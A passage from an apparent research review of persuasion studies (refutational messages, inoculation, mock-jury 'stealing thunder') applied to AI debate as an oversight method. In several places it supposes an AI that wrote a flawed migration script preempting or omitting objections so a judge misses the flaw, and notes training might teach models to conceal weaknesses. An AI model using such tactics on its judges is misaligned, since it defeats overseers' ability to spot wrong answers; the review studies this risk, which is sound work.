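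The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis in 1999 and repeats its main figures in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, refutational messages had an advantage over one-sided messages equivalent to a correlation of .08. Across 65 studies, non-refutational messages had a disadvantage equivalent to −.05.

These effects are small. Suppose equal numbers of people read each version and half of all readers accept the claim. A correlation of .08 then means that 54% of the refutational version's readers accept it, compared with 46% of the one-sided version's readers. If the yes-or-no answers come from splitting a rating scale in the middle, the gap is closer to 6 points than 8. Both gaps are in the same range as the 8.6 points by which jargon, padding and similar manipulations shifted verdicts in the experiment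 by Liu and colleagues.

| Comparison | Studies | Average correlation | Acceptance if half of all readers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational v. one-sided | 42 | .08 | 54% v. 46% |
| Non-refutational v. one-sided | 65 | −.05 | 47.5% v. 52.5% |
| Both two-sided types v. one-sided | 107 | −.002 | 50% v. 50% |
| More evidence v. less evidence | 31 | .225 | 61% v. 39% |

The last two rows come from O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), who reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices that persuaders make. Their data on one-sided and two-sided messages cover 20,111 people and combine refutational with non-refutational messages, which is why the average effect is almost exactly zero. Raising an objection seems to make a message slightly less persuasive, but answering it seems to more than make up for the loss.

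O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which give the range where the effect in a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. For two-sided messages, the interval runs from −.277 to .273. In the terms of the table, a new two-sided message might have an effect anywhere from a 28-point loss to a 27-point gain. Mixing the two types explains only part of this spread, since their averages are .13 apart. Wide intervals are normal in this field, and for 28 of the 30 choices the interval included both gains and losses. Giving more evidence was one of the two exceptions.

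Such a wide interval is a reason not to expect much from the technique when humans use it, but it is less reassuring about trained AI systems. The experiments test messages that somebody wrote once, whereas a model in training tries many versions and is rewarded for the ones that win. If some of the spread in results comes from wording and the choice of objections, not just from differences between topics and audiences, a trained model could learn to do much better than the 8-point average.

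### Two vaccine experiments

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, showed 543 people in China a false statement that doctors advise against flu vaccination in pregnancy, followed by a one-sided or two-sided correction. The one-sided correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The two-sided correction first acknowledged common worries about the vaccine and then answered them. Each correction carried a label naming the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission, or no source.

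Readers then rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine, from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right). Ratings averaged 5.65 after the two-sided correction and 5.34 after the one-sided correction. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or a correlation of roughly .13, which is somewhat above O'Keefe's average.

| Label on the correction | One-sided | Two-sided |
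|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| No named source | 5.26 | 5.59 |

Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the labels in how much the two-sided version helped, although the gain looks largest for the chatbot. They tested only one topic and did not measure what people believed beforehand. The experiment is also an imperfect test of preemptive rebuttal because readers had just seen the false claim, so the correction answered an objection that had already been raised, as live rebuttal does.

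In an earlier Japanese trial, the message did raise the objection first. In December 2020, Okuno, Arai and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines*, asked 1,184 people to imagine hearing about one of three vaccines, including one for a fictitious severe infectious disease. All participants read about the vaccine's benefits. The non-refutational version added that 15–30% of recipients have side effects. The refutational version added the same information and explained that most side effects are mild and pass within days, and that serious ones have been very rare. All participants then rated their willingness to have the vaccine before and after reading a further message about side effects.

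Among the roughly 400 people who read about the fictitious disease, those who read the one-sided message were less willing to have the vaccine than those who read either two-sided version. After the last message, anxiety about side effects rose in the one-sided group and fell in both two-sided groups. So admitting the side effects helped even when the message didn't answer the worry, although O'Keefe's meta-analysis found the opposite on average. Perhaps readers already expected a new vaccine to have side effects, so a message that left them out seemed evasive. That would fit Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky's finding about leaving out well-known facts.

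The regret result adds little, because Okuno and colleagues describe the measure in two opposite ways. People who read the refutational message scored higher than the one-sided group on "anticipated regret of inaction", which seems to favour the refutational version in particular. But the researchers define this measure in their methods as regret at having the vaccine and suffering side effects, and interpret it in their discussion as regret at not having the vaccine.

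### Why answered objections might persuade

The oldest explanation is credibility. A speaker who addresses opposing arguments may seem fairer and better informed, and people believe speakers they trust. Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the second claim in a 1951 paper reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). Yale students read short articles on four questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each question had one article arguing yes and one arguing no. The researchers attributed the same texts either to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to a distrusted one, such as *Pravda*. The net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's conclusion was 23.0% with trusted sources and 6.6% with distrusted ones.

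Trusted names appeared on both sides of every question, so that extra persuasion presumably led some readers to wrong conclusions. The advantage was gone four weeks later, but a judge who decides right after reading would have given a verdict by then.

It is less clear that refutation earns the trust. The discounting hypothesis fits Allen's averages, but averages of persuasion don't show why people were persuaded. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) measured trust directly. A speaker who restated an opponent's view accurately scored only 0.04 points higher on a seven-point scale than one who did not restate it at all, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the speaker restated the view without directly answering it.

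Another explanation is that readers think of fewer objections. Researchers test this by asking people to list their thoughts after reading. VanDyke, Lee and colleagues (2023) review earlier work in *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing* and report that refutational messages lead to more supportive thoughts and less counterarguing than one-sided messages. Anger may play a part, since calmer readers may be less inclined to argue back. *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger* (Ellwood, 2021) describes research in which refutational messages improved attitudes to vaccines by making readers less angry.

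This is the most worrying of the proposed mechanisms for a judge. An engineer loses nothing by dropping a worry about garbled letters after reading a correct answer to it. But an engineer who also stops looking for other problems will miss the one that the message leaves out. Counting objections can't separate these two cases, so researchers would have to record whether people still think of the specific objection that the message leaves out.

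A third possibility is that the message seems complete, so readers assume someone has already checked it. Xu and colleagues found that, in their statistical model, how persuasive readers thought the message was accounted for 0.28 of the 0.32-point two-sided advantage. This is weak evidence about completeness, because asking whether the arguments were convincing is close to asking whether the reader believed the conclusion. People also answered both sets of questions in the same sitting.

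*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that adding arguments makes the author seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. The first impression should make a message more persuasive and the second less, so answering fifteen objections won't necessarily persuade more than answering three.

Refutational messages may also be more persuasive because they usually contain more evidence. The Japanese message answered the worry about side effects by adding two facts in the vaccine's favour, and the wartime two-sided talk was four minutes longer. Adding evidence has a much larger average effect than sidedness does. A fair test of preemptive rebuttal would give both groups the same facts but present them as answers to objections in only one group. If the advantage disappeared, judges would have been responding to the evidence rather than the technique.

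### Weak and distorted objections

Quintilian warned students against choosing objections that are easy to meet. Modern experiments suggest that audiences who know a topic well notice when a speaker does this. In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (2021), Xu and Petty found that two-sided messages made people with strong moral views more open to the opposing position. They extended the finding to other strongly held attitudes in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (2022), with 963 people. According to the British Psychological Society, one of their follow-up experiments found that two-sided messages did no better than one-sided ones when they offered only weak arguments for the other side, such as that guns make upsetting loud noises.

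*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments in which believers in homeopathy read both the scientific consensus against it and some individual studies in its favour. Only the last experiment also had a group that read the consensus alone, and there the two-sided message changed reported beliefs no more than the consensus alone did.

Distorted objections are harder to spot than weak ones, because the reader needs to know what the real objection was. The closest evidence comes from three experiments by Younis, each with 200 people. Participants read six dialogues about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated A's view accurately, misrepresented it or didn't restate it, and in every case gave the same argument for the other charity.

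In a pretest, 81 people rated the accurate restatements 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy and the distorted ones 2.54, which confirmed that readers could tell them apart. In the main experiments, readers trusted B less when B misrepresented the view than when B restated it accurately (by 0.39 points) or did not restate it at all (by 0.35). They also found B's reply less reasonable (by 0.74 and 0.67 points, respectively). But misrepresentation had no significant effect on whether they agreed with B or on which charity they preferred.

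A judge reading a preemptive rebuttal has less to go on than these readers, who could see A's own words. The engineer who reads that two records with the same timestamp might overwrite each other has no original objection to compare this with. Even the losses of trust and perceived reasonableness that Younis found probably depend on seeing both versions. In a debate, the critic can supply the real objection, but only after the distorted one has made an impression on the judge. In the dialogues the original came first, so they don't show whether the speaker would still lose trust if the distorted version came first.

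Earlier experiments, which Younis reviews, suggest that the effect of distorting an opponent's argument depends on how much attention people pay. George Bizer and colleagues (2009) had people choose between two invented political candidates, one of whom sometimes misrepresented the other's view. The distortion had no effect over the whole sample or when participants thought the election was in their own state, but it helped the candidate when they thought it was in a distant state. Jennifer Schumann and colleagues found that people agreed less with speakers who distorted an opponent's argument than with those who did not. People also found distortions less acceptable when the French word *puisque* ("since") introduced them, perhaps because the word alerted readers to the misattributed claim.

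### When the conclusion is false

The messages in the two vaccine experiments defended accurate claims, while the wartime talks defended a claim that proved false. None of these studies applied the same treatment to both true and false claims, so they can't show which kind gains more from preemptive rebuttal. Even a precise average effect of 8 points wouldn't settle this, because the effect could be larger for either kind.

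Research on argument quality is a little more relevant to the question. In these experiments, some people read strong arguments, with good evidence and sound reasoning, and others read weak arguments for the same conclusion. Across 13 such studies, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that strong arguments were more persuasive, with an average correlation of .19. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* adds that this advantage grows when people have more reason to think about the message, for example because the topic affects them personally. A careful judge should therefore be harder to persuade with bad answers.

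Researchers often select strong arguments by testing which ones people find convincing, so a strong argument can support a false conclusion. Close attention should help the engineer see through the weak answer about matching counts. It helps much less when the message leaves out shared timestamps, because the engineer will find only good arguments in the other answers, however closely they read them.

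## Inoculation experiments on resistance to later arguments

Most experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages end once people have read the message. In a debate, the critic speaks next, so it matters how persuasive an objection still is after the first speaker has raised and answered it. Psychologists who study inoculation have tested something close to this since about 1960. They give people a mild version of an objection along with an answer, present the full version minutes or days later, and measure how strongly people still hold their original belief.

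### How inoculation works in theory

The psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that people almost never hear questioned, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. He called these cultural truisms. People hold them confidently but have no practice in defending them, so he expected a strong attack to weaken them a lot. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no immunity, and he expected a weakened objection to protect them as a vaccine would.

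Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, describe how a typical inoculation message works:

1. Threat. The message makes people realise that their belief is open to attack, often by warning them outright that someone will challenge it.
2. Weakened counterarguments. The message states a few of the objections they might hear.
3. Refutation. It answers each one.
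4. Resistance. People now have a reason to defend the belief and some material to do it with. When the strong attack comes, their belief changes less.

A message against teenage smoking might warn teenagers that friends will pressure them to smoke, mention the claim that smoking isn't really bad for you, and explain why that claim is wrong.

McGuire also expected inoculation to protect against objections that the message never mentions, because people who feel threatened look for more support for their belief. Compton and colleagues call this "umbrella protection". It would be a serious problem in a debate, since a critic couldn't avoid this effect by choosing a different objection.

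### The experiments of 1961

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis ran the first inoculation experiment with 130 students at the University of Illinois. The students read or wrote arguments for some truisms and rebuttals of objections to others. Two days later they read strong attacks on the truisms and rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) reports the average ratings.

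| Preparation | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, and no attack | 12.62 |
| None, then the attack | 6.64 |
| Supporting arguments, then the attack | 7.39 |
| Refuted objections, then the attack | About 10.2 |

Refuting the objections in advance prevented about 60% of the damage from a later attack, while supporting arguments prevented about 13%, which was not statistically significant. When no attack followed, however, supporting arguments produced the strongest belief, at 14.34. A judge's confidence before hearing the critic may therefore be a poor predictor of how well that confidence will hold up.

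Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refuting some objections to a belief also protects it against others. Vinson describes an experiment, probably theirs, in which the attack came a week after the refutations. The attack cut average belief from 13.23 to 5.73 among unprepared students, but only to 8.70 among students who had read refutations of different objections. Refuting the same objections did not work significantly better. Students also rated the credibility of the attacking arguments. Unprepared students gave them about 54 points out of 70, while students who had read refutations of those arguments gave them about 45. Students who had read refutations of other arguments did not differ significantly from this second group, so they found the attacking arguments less credible even though nobody had refuted them.

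McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, ran the whole experiment in one session, which is closer to the timing of a debate than a week's delay. He told 168 students that they were taking a test of analytic thinking and gave them five minutes to read each 600-word message. Average belief was 12.44 with no messages and 9.94 after an attack with no prior defense.

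| Preparation before the attack | Attack repeats the answered objections | Attack uses new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted objections only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refuted objections and supporting arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 |

Refutations on their own protected beliefs almost completely against the objections they had answered, but not against new ones. McGuire attributed this to people needing time to think of further arguments for a truism. In another experiment with no delay, which Vinson also describes, refutations reduced the effect of the attack by more than half when the attack repeated the same objections, but by only about 30% when it used new ones. The attack weakened beliefs so little that neither reduction was statistically significant.

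Messages that combined supporting arguments with refutations are the better model for preemptive rebuttal, because a speaker who answers objections normally also makes a positive case. They prevented about half the damage that new objections did to students' beliefs, far more than either did alone. McGuire thought the refutations made students take the supporting arguments seriously, which then helped them resist new objections. The combination also gave students twice as much to read, which may explain part of the gain.

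In half the conditions, the attack came before the defence. When the refutations answered the same objections the attack raised, belief ended at 12.31 in this order and at 12.16 in the usual defence-first order, a trivial difference. This is the closest the early experiments come to comparing preemptive rebuttal with live rebuttal, and answering first neither helped nor hurt, even though the judges then read the attack last.

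### A replication and a meta-analysis

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 679 Dutch university students and two truisms: that antibiotics have almost always benefited mankind, and that investing in education is very important. The attack came two to seven days after the preparation. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing.

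The 0.82-point advantage of inoculation over no preparation overstates the final gap in belief. Fransen and colleagues took the first measurement after the preparation, when the inoculated students already believed the truisms a little less than the others did. After the attack, inoculated students averaged 11.51 and unprepared students 10.91, a gap of 0.60 points. On the antibiotics truism alone, inoculated students did not resist significantly better than unprepared ones. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the sixty-year-old texts may have seemed out of date.

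A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation. Fransen and colleagues report its average effects as Cohen's *f*, which measures how far apart group averages are relative to the spread within groups. The effect was about .21 for inoculation compared with no treatment and .11 for inoculation compared with supportive messages, and the equivalent correlations are about the same. If half of all the people in a comparison keep their belief, a correlation of .21 means that about 60% of the inoculated and 40% of the untreated keep it. When inoculation is compared with supportive messages, the figures are about 55% and 45%. The average advantage of refutational over one-sided messages is only .08, so inoculation seems to do more to protect an existing belief than a refutational message does to create one.

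Several predictions of inoculation theory failed. Messages that made people feel more threatened did not produce significantly more resistance, nor did topics that people cared more about. McGuire had expected protection to grow for a while as people built up their defences, and then to fade, but Banas and Rains found it about as strong immediately as after a moderate delay. They did confirm that refuting other objections protected people as much as refuting the ones in the attack.

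That last result conflicts with McGuire's single-session experiment. The meta-analysis covers far more studies, but it leaves out McGuire's because they did not report enough statistics. So it can't explain why his students got no protection against new objections when they had read only refutations.

The failure of the threat prediction matters for debate because it bears on whether preemptive rebuttal could affect a neutral judge. If rebuttal works by making people feel that a cherished belief is in danger, it should have little effect on a neutral judge, but it could affect one if an objection simply seems less impressive once someone has answered it. The lower credibility ratings in the one-week experiment fit the second explanation, although the students who gave them held the belief under attack.

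### Better judgment or more suspicion

McGuire measured how well beliefs survived an attack, but a judge should sometimes be persuaded by an attack. Research on misinformation comes closer to measuring whether people resist only the arguments they should. The browser game *Bad News* teaches players about common techniques for producing false news, which is meant to help them resist it later. A similar game, *Go Viral!*, deals with misinformation about COVID-19. Early studies found that players rated false news as less reliable after playing, but this would also happen if the games had made them suspicious of everything.

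Researchers separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. It treats each news item as giving the reader some amount of evidence that it is true. The reader accepts items above a cut-off and rejects the rest. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true items that the reader accepts, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false items accepted. If *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, the two standard measures are:

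- d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*), which measures how well the reader tells true items from false ones.
- c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], which measures how sceptical the reader is. Zero is neutral, and higher values mean more scepticism.

The judge who accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones can change in several ways.

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
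| Original | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| More trusting | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| More sceptical | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Better at telling them apart | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is 20 points in each of the first three rows, so here it leads to the same conclusion as d′. The two measures diverge when acceptance rates are close to 0% or 100%. If the original judge became sceptical enough to accept only 5% of false claims, they would accept only 13% of true ones. The gap would shrink to 8 points, although the judge could tell true from false as well as before.

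*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of the two games using receiver operating characteristic curves, which require weaker assumptions than d′. These curves plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off on a rating scale. A reader's curve rises if they discriminate better, but becoming more sceptical only moves them along the same curve.

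When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination, and players rated all news as more false. If the true items in a test are obviously true, general suspicion mostly lowers the ratings of the false ones, which looks like better judgment. Four research teams that repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets also found that belief in true tweets fell about as much as belief in false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood, as when people turn down an effective vaccine.

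Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the 2023 reanalysis.

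Both teams agree that researchers must test belief in true news as well as false news, but they disagree about the results. The larger analysis, which covers 33 experiments, is the better guide to the average effect. Some of those experiments may still have shown no benefit, particularly where true and false items were hard to tell apart.

In a debate, the judge has to tell good objections from bad ones. The critic in the earlier example convinces the judge to reject 70% of false claims and 20% of true ones. Suppose preemptive rebuttal makes the judge more sceptical of every objection, with no change in d′, until the critic succeeds against only 40% of false claims. The critic would then succeed against about 5% of true claims. If half the claims are true and the judge accepts every claim that survives the critic, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 67%. So preemptive rebuttal could do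 harm just by making judges more suspicious of objections, even if they can still tell which ones are sound as well as before.

Even if the games do improve discrimination, preemptive rebuttal may not. The games' designers choose techniques they consider misleading, and they aim to help players spot false news. But a debater chooses to rebut objections that threaten its own side, and some of those objections may be correct.

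### Protecting false beliefs and blunting true messages

Inoculation doesn't depend on the belief being true. According to Compton and colleagues, adapting the method to a topic requires an audience that already holds the desired position and writers who know some of the counterarguments. A company or a government could meet both conditions while defending something false.

McGuire's own materials show this to some extent. After the experiment, he told students that he had written the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes", without necessarily following the evidence or expert opinion. One of his truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. His inoculation messages defended that claim alongside better ones, such as that penicillin is beneficial. But he reported averages over all four topics, so his results don't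 show whether the X-ray claim gained as much protection as the better ones.

Inoculation can also soften the effect of accurate bad news. *Immunizing with information* (Weiler, Matt and Hess, 2021) reports a 558-person experiment on warnings that a customer service chatbot might not understand a request. The chatbot's failure was real evidence about it, but the failure had less effect on whether people gave up on the chatbot if the warning had described its performance as low.

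This may have been reasonable, because someone who already knows that a chatbot often fails learns little from one more failure. By the same logic, an honest preemptive rebuttal should reduce a judge's reaction to an objection that it has fairly stated and answered. The rebuttal does harm when it reduces the reaction by more than the answer justifies, which the chatbot experiment could not detect. Weiler and colleagues also cite work by Wan and Pfau in which inoculation messages protected an organisation's reputation after a crisis. A test of harm would need cases where the organisation was at fault and cases where it wasn't.

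### From inoculation to a debate

Suppose the AI that wrote the flawed migration script raises the problem of shared timestamps itself and answers that the counts of records read and written match. A few minutes later, the critic explains how a record can go missing when two share a timestamp. In McGuire's single session, refutation protected students' beliefs best when the attack repeated objections they had just seen answered. If judges respond the same way, the critic's explanation will be much less persuasive.

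If the AI's message doesn't mention timestamps, the critic's objection about them is new. McGuire's results suggest that answering objections about dropped connections and garbled letters would not weaken it on its own. It might help if the message also gave positive reasons to trust the script, such as a successful test run, because McGuire's messages that combined both protected beliefs against new objections that came within minutes.

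Debates differ from these experiments in ways that should help the judge. McGuire's attacks developed the objections in detail but never mentioned the refutations that students had read. A critic in a debate can attack the AI's answer directly, though this leaves fewer words for explaining the flaw. The judge also knows that both sides are trying to persuade, whereas McGuire's students thought they were practising how to find the main point of a passage.

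The biggest difference between these experiments and judging AI arguments is prior commitment. McGuire chose beliefs that students already held at around 12 or 13 out of 15. Fransen and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 10 on either topic after the first session, which excluded the people most like an undecided judge. McGuire doubted that all his findings would carry over to controversial topics. He expected supporting arguments to work better there, because people who know that others disagree already have a reason to want them. An engineer reading about a new script may have no opinion to protect at first, but the AI's opening message may have given them one by the time the critic speaks.

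## Mock juries and one-sided evidence

A jury trial is the closest older parallel to AI debate. Unlike McGuire's students, who had firm beliefs to protect, jurors should start undecided, then hear two advocates who want opposite verdicts and choose between them. In a mock-jury experiment, people read, hear or watch an invented trial and give their own verdicts. Researchers change one thing between versions of the trial, such as who first mentions an embarrassing fact, and compare the verdicts.

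Because the trials are invented, nobody can say which verdicts are right. Some studies of AI debate avoid this problem by using detective stories with known culprits. Mock trials can therefore show whether a technique changes verdicts, but not whether it helps jurors tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They may also make tactics look more powerful than they usually are, because most experiments hold the evidence constant and measure only the other influences on a verdict. In *The Science of Advocacy*, a guide to the research for trial lawyers, Penrod, Linz and colleagues argue that evidence far outweighs all those other influences combined, so they expect tactics to matter mainly in close cases. People would presumably use AI debate on questions that look close to them, so tactics may still matter there.

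### Raising the damaging fact first

Trial lawyers disagree about whether to disclose a fact that hurts their own client. *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008) reviews the dispute and the experiments on it. Some lawyers oppose disclosure because they think jurors expect advocates to present their best case, and so will infer that a bad fact is important if the client's own lawyer raises it. Quintilian's retort, that nobody answers an unraised objection unless he knows it to be justified, relies on much the same inference. Other lawyers want to mention the fact first so that they can describe it in their own terms.

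Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, ran two simulated trials. In the first, 257 college students judged a defendant charged with assault who had earlier convictions for the same crime. In one version nobody mentioned the convictions, in another the prosecutor did, and in a third the defence lawyer disclosed them and argued that they had no bearing on guilt. Students were most inclined to believe the defendant was guilty when the prosecutor revealed the convictions, less inclined when the defence lawyer did, and least inclined when nobody did. Stanchi points out that in the third version the judge also told jurors that the convictions were irrelevant, so the result can't be attributed to the lawyer's tactic alone.

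The second trial, with 148 students, concerned a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer. The plaintiff's expert used medical records to argue that asbestos was the cause. But he had testified in an earlier trial that using medical records in this way was not scientifically valid.

| Who brought up the earlier testimony | Jurors who found for the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
| The expert himself | 65% |
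| The defence lawyer | 43% |

The expert gave the same answer whoever brought it up, that an expert could testify for both sides of such a controversial issue. The last two rows are therefore a rare direct comparison of preemptive and live rebuttal, and answering first gave an advantage of 22 percentage points. In McGuire's single-session experiment, by contrast, the order of refutation and attack made no difference.

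The 22-point difference is imprecise and may not carry over to AI debate. With about 50 students per version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 41 points. A witness who explains himself only under cross-examination may also seem to have been caught hiding something, whereas a debater who answers a critic is just taking the next turn. And the students' opinions on whether asbestos had caused the cancer, the kind of opinion that would decide an AI debate about a factual question, didn't differ significantly between versions.

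Other comparisons are less informative. One experiment that Stanchi describes compared preemptive rebuttal with no rebuttal at all. A family sued a carmaker after their son died when his car overturned, but he had been drinking, which hurt their case. Jurors gave less weight to the drinking if the family's lawyer warned them about it and answered it in her opening statement than if she never answered it. They also thought better of her and worse of the defence lawyer.

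### Admitting a fact without answering it

A preemptive rebuttal has to answer the opposing point, but a lawyer can steal thunder by revealing a damaging fact first, without explaining it. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) tested early disclosure with and without an explanation. Mock jurors read the transcript of a vehicular homicide trial that followed a head-on collision. The defendant had been drinking at a party beforehand. In one version, the prosecutor got him to admit this under cross-examination. In two others, he admitted it earlier, when his own lawyer questioned him. In one of these he added that he had felt able to drive, and in the other he gave no explanation.

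The bare admission led to significantly fewer guilty verdicts than the prosecutor's revelation did. The admission with an explanation also led to fewer, but that difference was not statistically significant. Dolnik and colleagues acknowledged that jurors may have found the explanation self-serving, so a better one might have worked. The result conflicts with O'Keefe's averages, in which messages that leave objections unanswered persuade less than messages that never mention them. But the defendant's alternative to admitting the fact was to have the prosecutor reveal it, rather than to keep it from the jury. The jurors who never heard about the drinking were the least likely to convict.

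A second experiment looked at why the admission helped. The prosecutor's later questions may have had less effect because jurors already knew the fact. If so, the tactic should have worked differently when the prosecutor didn't repeat the fact, but the verdicts were about the same. Alternatively, jurors may have reinterpreted the fact. They expect a lawyer to offer helpful evidence, so they may decide that a fact from the defendant's own side can't be very harmful. Jurors who had heard the admission did rate the evidence as weaker and less damaging, but the experiment couldn't show whether they formed that view before reaching a verdict or afterward to justify it.

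If reinterpretation is the cause, it explains how the Greek handbook's advice could work without protecting an existing belief. An engineer who sees the AI volunteer the shared timestamps might conclude that they can't be a serious problem. The critic would then have to explain the timestamps and also change the engineer's mind about how much they matter.

Whether this is bad depends on whether the fact is relevant. The judge in the assault trial told jurors that earlier convictions were irrelevant to guilt, so jurors who followed that instruction would reach the same verdict as if they had never heard of them. Stealing thunder moved verdicts in that direction. But drinking is plainly relevant to whether a driver caused a crash, and in that case the same tactic led jurors to discount evidence they probably should have used. These results don't suggest that jurors discount only the facts they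 should.

### Failures and attentive jurors

Most of the experiments that support stealing thunder come from Kipling Williams and his colleagues. In a master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, Kotowski (2004) tried to find the effect in three settings and mostly failed. Each of 180 students read a court scene, a scene about applying for a bank teller job, and a dating scene, and rated how persuasive the speaker was from 1 to 100. In the job scene, the damaging fact was that a previous employer had fired the applicant for stealing money.

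| Scene | No damaging fact | Someone else reveals it | Speaker admits it | Speaker admits and answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 48 | 46 | 43 | 46 |
| Job application | 67 | 53 | 42 | 46 |
| Dating | 59 | 50 | 62 | 54 |

In the court scene, even the damaging fact made no significant difference, so disclosing it first had no measurable harm to reduce. Kotowski also suspected that the 25-page booklet had left students with little motivation to think about any of the scenes. That makes the study a weak test of the tactic in court. The job scene is a better test because the fact seems to have mattered there. Applicants who admitted the theft were significantly less persuasive than applicants with no theft in their past, and they did no better than applicants whose theft someone else revealed.

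In the dating scene, speakers who answered the damaging fact were less persuasive than those who simply admitted it. This resembles the drink-driving result. But it was the only significant result in 27 tests of the effects of answering the fact and of the audience expecting it to come out, and chance alone would produce about one.

Kotowski's review of unpublished work includes a more favourable result. In a 1996 study, 70% of people agreed to a date with someone who told them about a recently diagnosed but curable sexually transmitted disease, compared with 50% when somebody else revealed it and 60% when nobody mentioned it. The results vary a lot and come from few independent teams, so the 22-point gap in the asbestos trial is probably at the high end of what a typical speaker could expect.

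Attention may explain some of the variation. Stanchi describes a 2006 experiment in which some mock jurors heard a quieter, faster recording of a trial, in more complex language, while judging its sound quality. The researchers told these jurors that they were only helping to test the materials. Other jurors heard a clear recording and were told that their answers were important. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only among the distracted jurors. Attentive jurors were, if anything, more likely to convict when the defence disclosed the damaging fact first, perhaps because they suspected a trick and overcorrected. By contrast, an unpublished 1995 study in Kotowski's review found a larger effect on people who were not mentally busy.

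If the 2006 result holds, paying judges well and giving them time should help. But those jurors were inattentive partly because of the material itself. An engineer who takes the decision seriously but has to follow an unfamiliar argument about batch copying may be closer to the inattentive jurors than to the attentive ones.

### When an opponent points it out

In one version of the second drink-driving experiment, the prosecutor accused the defendant of revealing damaging information first in order to manipulate the jury. This removed the benefit of disclosing first, and verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of jurors who had first heard about the drinking from the prosecutor.

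In a debate, a critic can always make such an accusation, and can make it just as easily against a speaker who is right. An AI with a sound migration script also raises shared timestamps before the critic does, and "it only mentioned this to make you stop worrying" fits that message as well as it fits the misleading one. If judges react equally in both cases, exposing the tactic cancels the technique effect and leaves discrimination as it would have been without the tactic. If they react as strongly as the attentive jurors may have done, a speaker loses by being candid, and training would teach models not to mention the weaknesses of their own answers.

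A critic can also point out that an advocate never produced the evidence they promised. In *Opening Statements in a Jury Trial*, Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (1981) studied a defence lawyer who said in his opening statement that he would present evidence of his client's innocence, but never did. Mock jurors treated the defence more favourably than when the lawyer had made no such promise. The advantage disappeared if the prosecutor reminded them in the closing argument that the evidence had never appeared.

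These jurors knew what the lawyer had promised and what evidence the trial contained, yet the empty promise still swayed them until someone pointed out that he hadn't kept it. Temple Law School's *Learning from Mistakes* attributes the benefit of such promises partly to jurors building a story from what they hear first and fitting later evidence into it. On that account, jurors can easily overlook a missing piece of evidence because their story already includes it.

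A preemptive rebuttal can contain the same kind of promise. The migration AI might write that a comparison of the two databases will show no missing records, and then never supply the comparison. A critic can point out that it is missing, and the engineer can check. Unlike an accusation of manipulation, this complaint is accurate only when the speaker hasn't supplied the promised evidence. Speakers with false claims should fail to supply it more often, so judges who respond to the complaint should get better at telling true claims from false ones. But the complaint works only when the speaker has said what evidence to expect, so a critic can't use it against the message that leaves out shared timestamps, because the speaker promised nothing about them.

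### Judging from one side's case

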